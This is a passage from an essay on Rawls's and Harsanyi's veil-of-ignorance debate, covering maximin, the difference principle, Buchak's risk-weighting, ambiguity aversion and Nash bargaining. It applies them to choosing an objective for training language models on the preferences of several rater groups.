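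These principles apply to the basic structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the political constitution, the economic system with its rules of property, and the family. Rawls starts there because these institutions affect people's prospects from birth. They also influence people's ambitions, which depend partly on what someone in their position can expect.

Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody has made can't bind anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original position is instead a way to work out what our existing convictions about fairness commit us to. If the set-up captures those convictions, we have reason to accept the result. This reply makes the set-up the main thing to argue about, including the stipulation that the parties have no probabilities, which Rawls says still needs a justification.

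### When it makes sense to prepare for the worst

The maximin rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. If policies P, Q and R from the earlier table were societies, and the scores were life prospects, the rule would select R, where the worst position scores 4. Rawls agreed with Harsanyi that it would be irrational to follow this rule in every uncertain choice. He thought it reasonable under three conditions, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

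1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
2. The rule guarantees an outcome that is already quite satisfactory, so the chooser cares little about getting more.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser would find intolerable.

If a score of 4 means a secure and free life and a score of 1 means persecution, it seems sensible to choose R and give up the chance of a 10 under P. But if 4 means a life of drudgery and 1 means slightly worse drudgery, the same choice seems too cautious.

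Rawls argues that the parties know too little about their society to make well-founded estimates of probabilities. They know that conditions would permit a democracy, but not whether people want one. His example is Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had the necessary wealth and education but lacked the political will. This argument will not satisfy someone who accepts Harsanyi's claim that every consistent chooser acts on some probabilities, and Rawls tries not to rely much on the parties' ignorance. He says that they need only lack well-founded probabilities to some degree, provided that the guaranteed outcome is good and the alternatives are bad enough.

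The guaranteed outcome is the position of the least advantaged in a society that follows Rawls's principles. They have the same liberties as everyone else, a fair chance at better positions, and enough income to make use of both. Much of Rawls's work tries to show that such a society is possible and would be good to live in even for them.

Rawls illustrates the intolerable alternatives with a small, weak religious minority whose freedoms get in the way of a large majority, so he does not need the familiar charge that utilitarianism could justify slavery. The principle of average utility seems to permit restricting those freedoms if the majority would gain enough. The parties don't know whether the citizens they represent belong to the majority or the minority. Rawls thinks a trustee who accepted the risk, hoping those citizens were in the majority, would fail to understand what a religious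 conviction is. Believers don't treat their obligations as something to trade for a chance of greater benefits.

Harsanyi later proposed leaving malice, envy and other antisocial preferences out of the sum, which would block some of these cases. Rawls replies that utilitarians traditionally counted every satisfaction, whatever its source, so Harsanyi needs to explain why he excludes some. Rawls suspects that the exclusion may rest on an unstated theory of basic rights. The exclusion also wouldn't apply to a majority that restricts a minority for some ordinary advantage, without ill will.

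### Whether this is expected utility after all

A utilitarian might say that Rawls has simply described people with an unusual utility function. Rawls credits this objection to the philosopher Allan Gibbard and discusses it using a graph in which utility drops steeply if a person loses the basic liberties and is nearly flat once the person has them.

Suppose, for illustration, that losing the basic liberties has a utility of 0, the position guaranteed by Rawls's principles has a utility of 95, and the best position has a utility of 100. Suppose also that choosing average utility leads either to losing the liberties, with probability p, or to the best position. The expected utility of that choice is 100 × (1 − p), which exceeds 95 only if p is below 5%. So someone who maximises expected utility might well choose Rawls's principles, even with no special fear of risk.

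But the choice would still depend on p. If the parties knew that the danger was only 1%, the gamble would be worth 99 and they should take it. The argument therefore also requires either that the parties can't rule out a substantial danger, or that losing the liberties is so bad that no realistic probability is low enough to justify the gamble. Rawls's remarks about religious conviction support the second claim. They amount to the position that Daskal described, that no gain in income justifies even a tiny risk to the liberties.

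Rawls accepts calling the curve a utility function but denies that this makes his theory utilitarian. He bases the curve on what people need as free and equal citizens, not on what they actually prefer. Harsanyi derives utilities from each person's own choices among gambles, so those utilities would reflect a person's willingness to risk their political rights for money. This disagreement seems deeper than the one about caution. Harsanyi and Rawls could agree on how to choose under uncertainty and still reach different principles, because they disagree about which interests the choice should protect.

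### Agreements that people can keep

Rawls also argues against average utility on the ground that the parties are making an agreement. People can't agree to something in good faith while intending to escape the consequences if it goes badly, though they can rationally take a chance with that intention. The parties commit the citizens they represent to living by the chosen principles permanently and supporting them willingly, so they have to consider whether those citizens could do so. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment.

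If you belong to the religious minority and lose your freedom of worship because the majority gains more than you lose, an agreement on average utility requires you to accept this as just and help uphold it. You couldn't object that the loss was unforeseen, since your trustee knew it might happen. If the trustee doubts that you could accept the loss, they shouldn't make this agreement when another would protect everyone's liberties.

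*The Strains of Commitment* stresses that this argument does not depend on any case for maximin as a rule of rational choice. You could think average utility is the better bet and still refuse to promise to abide by it.

Rawls also argued in his 1971 book that a cautious choice in the original position would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thought the opposite, because you would have a legitimate complaint if your ancestor had voted to give undue priority to the worst-off and you had to go without a life-saving drug or a university education as a result. This reply is fair when both sides stand to lose something equally serious. It is weaker for religious freedom, because equal liberty doesn't require the majority to give up its own religion.

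### Three ideas that people call Rawlsian

The word "maximin" has caused much confusion, some of it Rawls's own doing. Shenoy and Martin list several publications from the 1970s in which he explicitly described the difference principle as a maximin principle. But in one of them, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also warned that the criterion for a fair distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and said he would give reasons for the criterion that were completely independent of the rule.

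The simpler idea of making the lowest utility as high as possible is also often called Rawlsian. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson discusses a version by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, which is to maximise the happiness of the worst-off person. Gibson calls this loosely Rawlsian in inspiration but finds its relation to Rawls's considered view unclear.

| Idea | What it ranks | What "worst" refers to | Where it applies |
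|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin rule | One chooser's options | The worst outcome the chooser might get | Uncertain choices that meet the three conditions |
| Difference principle | Social and economic institutions | The lowest lifetime expectation of primary goods | The basic structure, once equal liberties and fair opportunity are in place |
| Maximise the lowest utility | Any set of distributions | The lowest utility that any person or group has | Anywhere |

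The worst-group objective in AI training most resembles maximising the lowest utility, with a learned reward in place of utility. Rawls didn't argue for maximising the lowest utility or the lowest reward, so a developer who cites him needs a further reason to think his arguments apply.

### Who counts as worst off

Rawls measures how well off people are by the primary goods they can expect over a complete life. These expectations depend on the class people are born into, their natural abilities and the opportunity to develop them, and their luck in matters such as illness and unemployment. Because everyone in his ideal society already has equal liberties and fair opportunity, he identifies the least advantaged as the income class with the lowest expectations. Having a miserable year, or having expensive tastes and a good salary, doesn't put someone in that group.

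"The least advantaged" is a position, and different people may occupy it under different institutions. Rawls explains this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about three possible constitutions for India in 1800. The numbers are shares of primary goods:

| Constitution | Indians | British |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 |

The difference principle selects constitution 3 because its worst-off group has 115, compared with 110 under constitution 2. The Indians are worst off under constitution 3, and they could object that constitution 2 would have given them 120. Rawls answers that the principle doesn't guarantee any named group its best possible result. It compares the worst-off group in each society, whichever group that is.

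He also thinks the example is unrealistic, since a society with fair opportunity would have Indians and British people at every income level. Normally, then, ethnic groups aren't the relevant positions. He makes an exception where a society gives people unequal rights or opportunities because of their race or sex. There we also have to judge its institutions from the point of view of the people who have less.

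Because maximin compares only the worst-off, it leaves many ties. Two societies rank equally if their worst-off members are equally well off, even if everyone else is far better off in one of them. The usual remedy is leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", which breaks these ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on until there is a difference. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured this version when a more specific principle was necessary.

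Leximin breaks ties without balancing gains against losses. In one of Gibson's examples, three people have 6, 6 and 2 in one distribution and 55, 5 and 2 in another. Leximin ranks 6, 6 and 2 higher because the second worst-off person has 6 instead of 5, even though the best-off person has 49 less.

### The case for the difference principle

In his restatement, Rawls splits the argument into two comparisons. In one, the parties choose between his principles and average utility alone. He thinks the argument from intolerable outcomes is quite decisive there, but that it mainly supports equal liberties and does little to support the difference principle.

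The other comparison is with a much more attractive theory, which Rawls calls restricted utility. It has the same equal liberties and fair opportunity, and it guarantees everyone a minimum income. Above that minimum, society maximises average utility. Nobody faces persecution or destitution under either option, so the condition about intolerable outcomes no longer holds. Rawls also sets aside all arguments from probability. Any defence he gives of the difference principle here therefore cannot rely on the maximin rule.

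His main argument is about reciprocity. Suppose that a society has a more advantaged and a less advantaged group of equal size, and that it starts by dividing income equally. Paying some people more can encourage training and effort, which increases what there is to share. Rawls draws a curve showing what each group gets as the rewards of the more advantaged rise. The letters below are his, and the numbers are invented:

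| Point on the curve | More advantaged | Less advantaged | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| D | 20 | **16** | 36 | 320 |
| N | 24 | 15 | 39 | **360** |
| B | 28 | 12 | **40** | 336 |

The difference principle selects D. Moving from equal division to D benefits both groups, but beyond D the more advantaged can gain only if the less advantaged lose. If utility rises in proportion to primary goods, the product of the two groups' utilities is highest at N, the Nash point, and their sum is highest at B, the Bentham point.

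Rawls argues that free and equal citizens have no reason to accept less than an equal share unless the inequality works to everyone's benefit. They would therefore agree to move to D and stop there. D satisfies the condition that the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off. N and B violate it, because the worse-off could have more if the better-off took less.

The more advantaged might reply that stopping at D is a loss for them too. In the example, going from B back to D takes 8 from them and gives the others only 4. Rawls answers that they have already been lucky. They did nothing to deserve their natural talents or the families they were born into, and the difference principle still lets them earn more by using those talents, as long as this helps people who had worse luck.

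Rawls admits there may be other reasonable conditions of reciprocity, though he finds it hard to imagine one. But one fairly obvious candidate is that everyone should do better than under equal division. D, N and B all meet that condition in this example. To single out D, Rawls needs the stronger claim that every gain to the better-off must also benefit the worse-off. A defender of restricted utility could share his commitment to equal citizenship and still doubt that stronger claim.

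Other reasons concern how the principles would work in public life. We can observe income and rights, but finding the distribution that maximizes utility requires a measure of utility that people with opposed interests would all trust. Rawls expects disputes over that measure to breed suspicion. He also argues that restricted utility demands more of people, because the less advantaged must accept a lower position for life so that people who already have more can gain. They could do this willingly only if they identified strongly with others' interests, which Rawls thinks is a weaker motive than the tendency to return benefits we receive.

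### How much a guaranteed minimum changes

Restricted utility is hard to assess without knowing where the minimum is set. In the table, a minimum of 11 for each group leads to B, a minimum of 13 to N, and a minimum of 16 to D. In 1971, Rawls suggested that people who set the minimum at a sensible level might be relying on the difference principle without realising it. He later withdrew this suggestion and credited the philosopher Jeremy Waldron with showing that the minimum can be set independently of that principle, at what people need for a decent human life.

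With that minimum in place, the strains of commitment are less severe. Rawls distinguishes two ways they can be too great. People may become bitter and ready to resist, or they may withdraw from public life and stop thinking of society's principles as their own. He grants that meeting everyone's basic needs would prevent the bitterness, but he doubts that it would prevent the withdrawal, because people also need to see that the greater wealth of others benefits them.

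This is partly a prediction about psychology, and Rawls offers no evidence for it beyond common sense. He acknowledges that the two theories might set similar minimums in practice, and that the comparison with restricted utility is less conclusive than the one with average utility alone. That seems right, since his arguments for protecting basic liberties are considerably stronger than his arguments for choosing D over a society with the same liberties, a decent minimum and a somewhat higher average.

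### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi wrote his critique in 1973 and published it in 1975, long before the restatement. In his best-known example, a person in New York has two job offers: a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires flying there. The worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, which is worse than being stuck in a poor job in New York. The maximin rule therefore requires the person to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much they would prefer the Chicago job.

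Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity. As the chance of a disaster shrinks towards zero, its influence on a decision should shrink too, but under maximin it stays the same. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the New York job 60 and the Chicago job 100. Maximising expected utility favours Chicago whenever the chance of a fatal plane crash on the way there is below 40%, while maximin favours New York even if that chance is one in a billion.

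This objection is decisive against maximin as a general rule, but Rawls didn't propose it as one. His conditions for using maximin lead to the same choice as Harsanyi's approach in this case, because only the condition about intolerable outcomes is met. We have good evidence about the risk of flying, and a tedious, badly paid job isn't a satisfactory minimum. Harsanyi accepted that maximin gives reasonable results in some situations, but said that these are the ones where its expected utility is roughly as high as that of the best available choice. The example with utilities of 0, 95 and 100 suggests that he was largely right.

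Harsanyi then considers a case of distribution in which a doctor has two patients who will both die of pneumonia without an antibiotic, but has only enough for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires the doctor to treat B, who is worse off, although A would benefit far more.

In another example, a society has met the material needs of its two members and has resources left over. It can teach advanced mathematics to A, who is exceptionally gifted and longs to learn it, or give remedial training to B, who has a severe intellectual disability. The training might teach B to tie shoelaces and would give B some minor satisfaction. Harsanyi again thinks that the difference principle favours B and that common sense favours A.

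Harsanyi quotes Rawls's reply, from a 1974 article, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to how doctors treat patients or universities treat students. Harsanyi objects that the choice between two patients can be scaled up to a country deciding, for hundreds of thousands of patients, whether to give priority to those who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill. He asks what number of people could possibly mark the point where one moral principle replaces another.

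This would be a good answer if Rawls had meant only the number of people. But the basic structure is a kind of institution, and a large hospital system needn't follow the same principles as a constitution. The distinction still doesn't solve the problem, because a national health service affects people's prospects over their whole lives, which was Rawls's reason for starting with the basic structure.

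The restatement allows a better reply, that Harsanyi has misidentified the worst-off. The difference principle compares income classes by their primary goods. The patient with cancer might be rich and so belong to the most advantaged group. Rawls also assumes that everyone is able to take a normal part in social cooperation, which may not be true of B in the teaching example. Harsanyi's cases therefore count against maximising the lowest utility, where the patient's suffering and the student's disability matter directly, but not against the difference principle as Rawls defines it.

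If, as that defence implies, severe illness and disability don't affect who counts as worst off, the difference principle gives little guidance about some of the people with the strongest claims to help. Rawls treats health care as a separate question for this reason. Someone who thinks health care belongs at the centre of a theory of justice might prefer a measure closer to utility, but would then have to answer Harsanyi's examples.

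### Objections to the difference principle itself

Rawls recognises that the difference principle has a continuity problem. If the curve is almost flat around D, then just before D the principle might let the rich gain enormously because the poor would gain a tiny amount. Just after D, it would forbid an enormous gain to the rich because the poor would lose a tiny amount. In both cases, a trivial change for the poor seems to have too much influence on whether the rich may gain.

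Rawls replies that real societies that satisfy his other principles are unlikely to have curves like this. With fair opportunity, more people train for the well-paid jobs, and competition holds down the highest incomes. If the rich could still gain a great deal while the poor lost little, the government could tax some of the gain and give it to the poor. He adds that if competition did not work this way, we might have to reconsider the difference principle.

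This may be true of modern economies, but it means the difference principle gives acceptable results only if certain facts hold. Rawls does not let utilitarians defend equal liberty in a similar way, by predicting that persecution would never maximise utility in practice. His own reliance on facts is perhaps less worrying, since a wrong prediction would reduce people's income, not their freedom. But it makes the principle hard to apply where nobody can transfer the gains, or where there is no reason to expect the curve to have a suitable shape.

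Harsanyi also objected that the difference principle seems to forbid any net saving for the future. Technical progress will probably make later generations richer even if we save nothing on balance, so net saving would transfer resources from a poorer generation to a richer one. Rawls avoided this conclusion by using a different argument for savings, in which the parties care about their descendants. Harsanyi considered that an arbitrary addition, though he admitted that utilitarianism also had trouble with savings. Frank Ramsey's well-known 1928 calculation implied that people should save more than half of national income, and Harsanyi had to revise Ramsey's assumptions about the benefits of wealth to get a lower figure.

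He also attacked the strict priority of liberty. He argued that economic growth in a poor country might require some limits on civil liberties, and that philosophers should not rule out even the smallest restriction no matter how much it would raise living standards. Rawls's claim may not cover the poorest countries, because he assumes conditions in which a constitutional democracy is already possible. The disagreement remains for countries that meet this condition, and the difference principle has no bearing on it.

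Harsanyi still expected the two theories to recommend similar policies in most situations. He recommended maximin to economists as an approximation because it requires less information about people's utilities. For example, he thought that if a study based on maximin found that the top rate of income tax should be 50%, a utilitarian could treat this as an upper limit and guess that the best rate was a little lower.

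## Positions between the sum and the minimum, including the Nash product

Someone behind a veil of ignorance can take a position between maximising the average and considering only the worst outcome. Most cautious people would give up some of the average to make the worst outcome less bad. How much they would give up determines which aggregation objective their choice supports, and one particular degree of caution supports the Nash product.

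### How caution changes the objective

Suppose again that a chooser has an even chance of landing in either group under P, Q or R. This time the scores are amounts of something good, such as income or well-being, and the chooser is cautious about gambling with them. A common way to represent caution is to let each extra unit matter less the more a person already has. If the value of a score is its logarithm, going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 5 to 10. The expected value of a policy is then

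½ log V₁ + ½ log V₂ = ½ log(V₁ × V₂).

A larger product always has a larger logarithm, so this chooser ranks policies by the Nash product with each zero point set at 0. The expected logarithm is 1.15 for P, 1.52 for Q and 1.39 for R, so the chooser picks Q.

The logarithm belongs to a family of formulas in which one number, γ, sets the degree of caution. These formulas give a score V the value V^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log V when γ is 1. For each policy, the table shows the guaranteed score that the chooser would find exactly as good as the gamble.

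| γ | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5.50** | 5.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | **4.79** | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | **4.58** | 4 |
| 2 | 1.82 | **4.20** | 4 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.90 | **4** |
| 10 | 1.08 | 3.24 | **4** |

At γ = 0 the chooser maximises the average, as Harsanyi's observer does. As γ rises, the values of P and Q fall towards their minimums of 1 and 3. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1973 discussion of Rawls that maximin is the limit as γ goes to infinity.

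The chooser switches from P to Q when γ is about 0.27 and from Q to R when it is about 2.63, so choosing R here takes strong but not unlimited caution. At γ = 3, however, the chooser would still prefer a policy that scored 20 and 3 to R. Only a chooser who follows maximin would refuse every trade of a lower minimum for a higher score elsewhere.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) applies the same family to a language model that can question users before answering. One test uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system asks about some kinds and guesses the rest, and each question reduces the user's utility by 0.3 times what a correct guess adds. At γ = 0 the best number of questions is four, which gives the highest average but serves people with common tastes better than others. The best number rises to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10.

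Park and colleagues apply the formula to what each user ends up with and then take the average. Under their version, choosing at random between responses never helps. Developers who use the Nash objective usually multiply the groups' average scores instead, and then a random mixture can help, as it did with outputs A and C in the coin example.

Harsanyi objected that proposals of this kind count caution twice. If the scores are the observer's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already reflect every choice the observer would make between gambles. Saying that P is worth 5.5 and Q is worth 5 just means that the observer would choose P. Likewise, if Ann's utility is the logarithm of her income, going from $40,000 to $80,000 already adds no more utility than going from $20,000 to $40,000. Taking the logarithm of her utility would discount the larger gain again for the same reason.

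This reply is right about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but it doesn't apply to someone who starts from income, or from well-being in Sen's sense, because those numbers don't include any attitude to risk. Rewards don't either, so a developer who takes their logarithm isn't counting risk aversion twice, but can't claim to represent the raters' own risk aversion.

### Weighting people by rank

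Harsanyi's reply also assumes that a rational chooser maximises expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, rejects this, while accepting the equal-chance assumption and that the choosers can compare everyone's utilities. On Buchak's view, a person's choices depend on how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how willing they are to accept a worse result in bad scenarios in exchange for a better one in good scenarios. The theory represents this willingness separately from utility, so it doesn't count caution twice.

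Buchak's example is a person with a dull, safe job worth 4 who could join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. One way to find its expected utility is to start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement. The person is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1:

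1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

That is slightly better than the safe job. A cautious person gives less weight to improvements that might not happen. If they square each probability, the start-up is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001,

and they keep the safe job. Someone who follows maximin gives no weight at all to any improvement that isn't certain.

Behind the veil, the chance of landing in a position is the share of people who occupy it, so the same calculation ranks distributions. With two equal groups, everyone gets at least the lower score, and half also get the difference between the two scores. If w is the weight on that half, P is worth 1 + 9w, Q is worth 3 + 4w and R is worth 4. The chooser picks P when w is above 0.4, Q when it is between 0.25 and 0.4, and R when it is below 0.25. A chooser who squares the chance of one half gets a w of 0.25, and so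 values Q and R at 4 and P at 3.25.

At that value of w, the worse-off group counts three times as much as the better-off group. A weighted sum could do the same for P, Q and R by giving group 2 three times the weight of group 1. But Buchak attaches the weights to ranks rather than to particular groups, so policy S, which scores 1 for group 1 and 10 for group 2, is also worth 3.25.

Buchak's rule also differs from the Nash product. It gives a gain more weight when the group that receives it ranks below others, whereas the Nash product gives a gain more weight when the group's own score is low, whatever anyone else has. Under Buchak's rule, raising the lower group by 1 adds 0.75 whether it starts at 1 or at 100, as long as it remains the lower group.

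The rule also violates independence, the condition that Diamond attacked, so Harsanyi would have had to defend that condition to resist it.

Even if caution is rational, it may not be required, but Buchak argues from how we choose for others that everyone behind the veil should be cautious. Suppose an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, which you think is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly help a pulled muscle. You might choose heat for yourself, but if you don't know which risks your acquaintance would take, it seems you should choose ice. Buchak concludes that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable, and that people behind the veil should do this too.

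The qualification about reasonableness rules out maximin. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat, and someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is too cautious. Buchak similarly argues about fairness that the better-off can quite easily accept losing 20 units so that the worse-off gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000 for the same gain.

I find this more convincing than maximin, but "the most cautious reasonable attitude" doesn't specify a value for w. The argument supports Q if the limit is 0.3 and R if it is 0.2.

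Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the equal-chance assumption, which Buchak adopts from Harsanyi without argument. To apply Buchak's formula to principles for the basic structure, the parties must know how many people would belong to each social class under each principle. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. These numbers depend on which jobs a society needs, what wages would fill them, how much people value leisure, and how much they envy one another.

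Buchak answers that knowing the class sizes wouldn't bias anyone. If we discovered that some arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class, the veil wouldn't need to hide it. Weithman replies that preventing bias isn't the veil's only purpose. He argues that citizens should be able to use principles of justice to criticise their society, including the inequalities of power that help determine its class sizes. They can't do so if the parties took those class sizes as given when they chose the principles.

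Weithman limits the objection to the basic structure and allows that Buchak's approach may suit questions such as how to share scarce medical resources. A developer can count the raters in each group, so not knowing the group sizes is less of an obstacle. Taking those sizes as given is still a worry, because they may reflect only whom the developer hired.

### When the chances are unclear

A person might have a rough idea of the chances but not trust any exact figure. Such a person stands between Harsanyi's chooser, who has exact probabilities, and Rawls's, who has no reliable ones.

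Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses two coins to illustrate ambiguity aversion, economists' term for a preference for known chances. You know that one coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You should think heads is 50% likely for both, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin.

Harsanyi claims that anyone who chooses consistently acts on some set of probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) describes a version of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg that bears on this claim. Urn A holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and urn B holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people choose to draw from urn A when a red ball wins $10, and again when a white ball does. The first choice makes sense only if they think urn B has more than 49 white balls, and the second only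 if they think it has fewer. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People often stick to both after noticing the conflict, so Harsanyi would have to show that they are making a mistake.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a simple rule in 1989 that shows what such caution could mean behind the veil. The chooser judges each option by the least favourable probabilities they can't rule out. Suppose they think the chance of landing in group 2 is between 30% and 70%. At 70%, P has an expected score of 3.7, Q of 4.2 and R of 4, so they choose Q. If they can't rule out any probability, they consider only each option's lowest score and choose R.

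Stefánsson uses a different theory that also allows for the kind of caution Buchak describes. He argues that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unclear probabilities, is a form of risk aversion. So if people behind the veil should be as cautious as is reasonable, they should also be averse to ambiguity. The result is a form of egalitarianism that differs from the views of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak.

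Stefánsson doesn't insist that we accept this conclusion. A utilitarian could instead take it as a reason to think that people behind the veil should ignore ambiguity, or as a reason to stop relying on the veil. He also suggests that the veil may not be able to settle the debate, since small changes in the set-up change the result. This seems true of the arguments so far, which have supported P, Q and R in turn using the same scores.

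### Whether the parties would reject Rawls's principles

Some critics try to avoid the dispute about caution by arguing that no attitude to risk could justify choosing the difference principle if an alternative were better for every party, whoever they turned out to be.

Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that there are such cases even if the parties can't assign probabilities to being any particular person. Suppose a society of 100 people can either give everyone a score of 4 or hold a fair lottery that leaves one person with 3 and everyone else with 50. Somebody is certain to end up with 3 after the lottery, so a difference principle applied to final results favours giving everyone 4. But each party can tell from the lottery's odds alone that, whoever they are, they would have a 99% chance of getting 50.

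An argument like this assumes that the parties should agree on whatever gives each of them the best individual prospects. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that extending individual rationality to a collective choice begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. Their reply is rather weak when the loser gets 3 instead of 4, but it would be much stronger if the loser became a slave, because the parties would have to ask whether that person could accept the agreement. The political theorist Hun Chung also rejects Gustafsson's examples, in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021).

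Chung (2022) nevertheless argues, in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, that the parties would choose utilitarianism. He models an economy with a more productive group and a less productive one. Everyone's well-being is the square root of their income plus their leisure time. The more productive group earns β times as much per hour, and the government taxes its earnings and gives the money to the other group.

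In Chung's model, the tax rate that maximises total well-being is (β − 1)/2β. The difference principle permits any rate up to twice that, because the less productive group's income is the same at all of these rates. Chung assumes that a Rawlsian society would choose the highest permitted rate, since this gives the less productive group more leisure. When β is above 3, the higher tax discourages so much work that both groups are worse off than under the utilitarian rate. Chung suggests that real gaps are this large, noting that the average income of the richest fifth of Americans was 9.4 times that of the poorest fifth.

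However, the result depends on people working a negative number of hours. When β is 3, the utilitarian tax raises 0.5 units of income for the less productive group. Chung's formula gives this group a final income of 0.25, which is possible only if its members work −0.25 units of time and so have more leisure than the total time available. If working time can't fall below zero, they stop working and keep the full 0.5.

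With that correction, the difference principle selects a tax rate of 50% whenever β is above 2, because this rate raises the most money for the less productive group. No other rate gives that group higher well-being, so the utilitarian rate never makes both groups better off in this model. A different economy might still produce the result Chung wants, but the parties would need evidence that they live in one.

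### Nash's bargain

The Nash product has a separate justification that needs no veil. In 1950 Nash considered two people who know who they are and what they want, and who could both gain from a deal. His model contains the pairs of utilities they could reach by agreeing, including by tossing a coin between two deals. It also contains a disagreement point, the pair of utilities they get if they fail to agree. Nash looked for a rule that selects one deal in every such situation and meets four conditions:

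1. No other available deal is better for one person without being worse for the other.
2. If the two people's situations are identical, they get the same utility.
3. Changing the unit or the zero of one person's utility scale makes no difference to which deal the rule selects.
4. If the rule selects a deal and some of the other deals then become unavailable, it still selects that deal.

Only one rule meets all four, which is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

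We can see why from P, Q and R. We set the disagreement point at 0 for both groups. Condition 3 lets us measure group 1's scores in units of 7 and group 2's in units of 3, so Q becomes (1, 1), P becomes (1.43, 0.33) and R becomes (0.57, 1.33). No policy or blend of policies now has a total above 2, so the available scores all lie within a larger set that contains every pair of non-negative scores with a total of at most 2. The two groups are in identical situations in that larger set, so conditions 1 and 2 select (1, 1). By condition 4, the rule must also select (1, 1), which is Q, from the original set.

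In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted the idea to judging social welfare for any number of people. They replaced the disagreement point with an origin, a state that is worse for everyone than any of the options. They derived a rule that ranks options by the product of everyone's gains over that origin, from conditions that include treating people alike and respecting unanimous preferences. Nobody bargains in their version, so the origin doesn't have to be what would happen if talks failed.

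Bargaining and choice behind a veil are very different kinds of agreement. Kis notes in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that bargaining theories depend on the parties' bargaining abilities and resources, while theories of consensus can set these aside. Behind the veil there may be nothing to bargain about; Stefánsson, for instance, treats the choice there as one individual's. Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice because it lets people benefit from their power to threaten others.

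Caution also helps whoever turns out to be worst off when people choose behind the veil, but it hurts the cautious person in a bargain. Suppose two people get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $100. If one person's utility equals the money they receive and the other's equals its square root, maximizing the Nash product gives the second, more cautious person about $33.

Another argument from behind a veil of ignorance leads to the Nash product. *On Measuring Welfare 'Behind a Veil of Ignorance'* considers people with different attitudes to risk who judge income distributions. If any of them can veto accepting a distribution, the most cautious person decides, and the result is maximin. If any of them can veto rejecting it, the boldest person decides, and for the range of attitudes considered in the paper, the result is the geometric mean, which ranks distributions as the Nash product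 does.

### What the disagreement point could be

Nash's conditions don't determine the disagreement point, which sets each group's zero point and can change which policy is chosen. In the table, each pair of zero points leads to a different policy. A policy that leaves a group below its zero point is not an acceptable deal.

| Zero points for groups 1 and 2 | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 | **21** | 16 |
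| 9 and 0 | **1** | group 1 refuses | group 1 refuses |
| 0 and 3 | group 2 refuses | 0 | **4** |

A group that does well without an agreement gets more from the agreement. A developer also has to exclude the refused policies before multiplying. Otherwise a policy that leaves both groups below their zero points could have the highest product, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

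For a language model, the most convenient disagreement point is the model before preference training. The developer already has it and can score its outputs with each group's reward model. But if that model suits group 1, group 1 gets a high zero point and the Nash objective preserves its advantage. It is also unclear why disagreement among raters should lead anyone to release that model.

Having no model is closer to the outcome of a failed negotiation. Each group would then use search engines, other companies' models or human experts instead. Groups with good alternatives would have high zero points and so a strong bargaining position. The developer would also struggle to measure these zero points, since a reward model scores outputs and can't score the absence of a model.

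Using a refusal to answer as the fallback for a controversial question favours people who don't mind silence. A reward model can score a refusal like any other output. If group 2 scores a refusal 3 and group 1 scores it 0, the last row of the table applies and the developer trains R, so group 1 loses influence because it needs an answer.

The developer could instead follow Kaneko and Nakamura and use an output that everyone finds terrible, such as gibberish, as the zero point. This avoids rewarding groups for their alternatives, but there is usually no worst possible output, and the choice of zero point still affects the result. If the zero point is −100 for both groups, the products are 11,110 for P, 11,021 for Q and 10,816 for R. P has the largest product whenever the common zero point is below −11. When the zero point is low enough, the gains are almost the same in proportion, and the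 Nash objective selects the same output as the sum.

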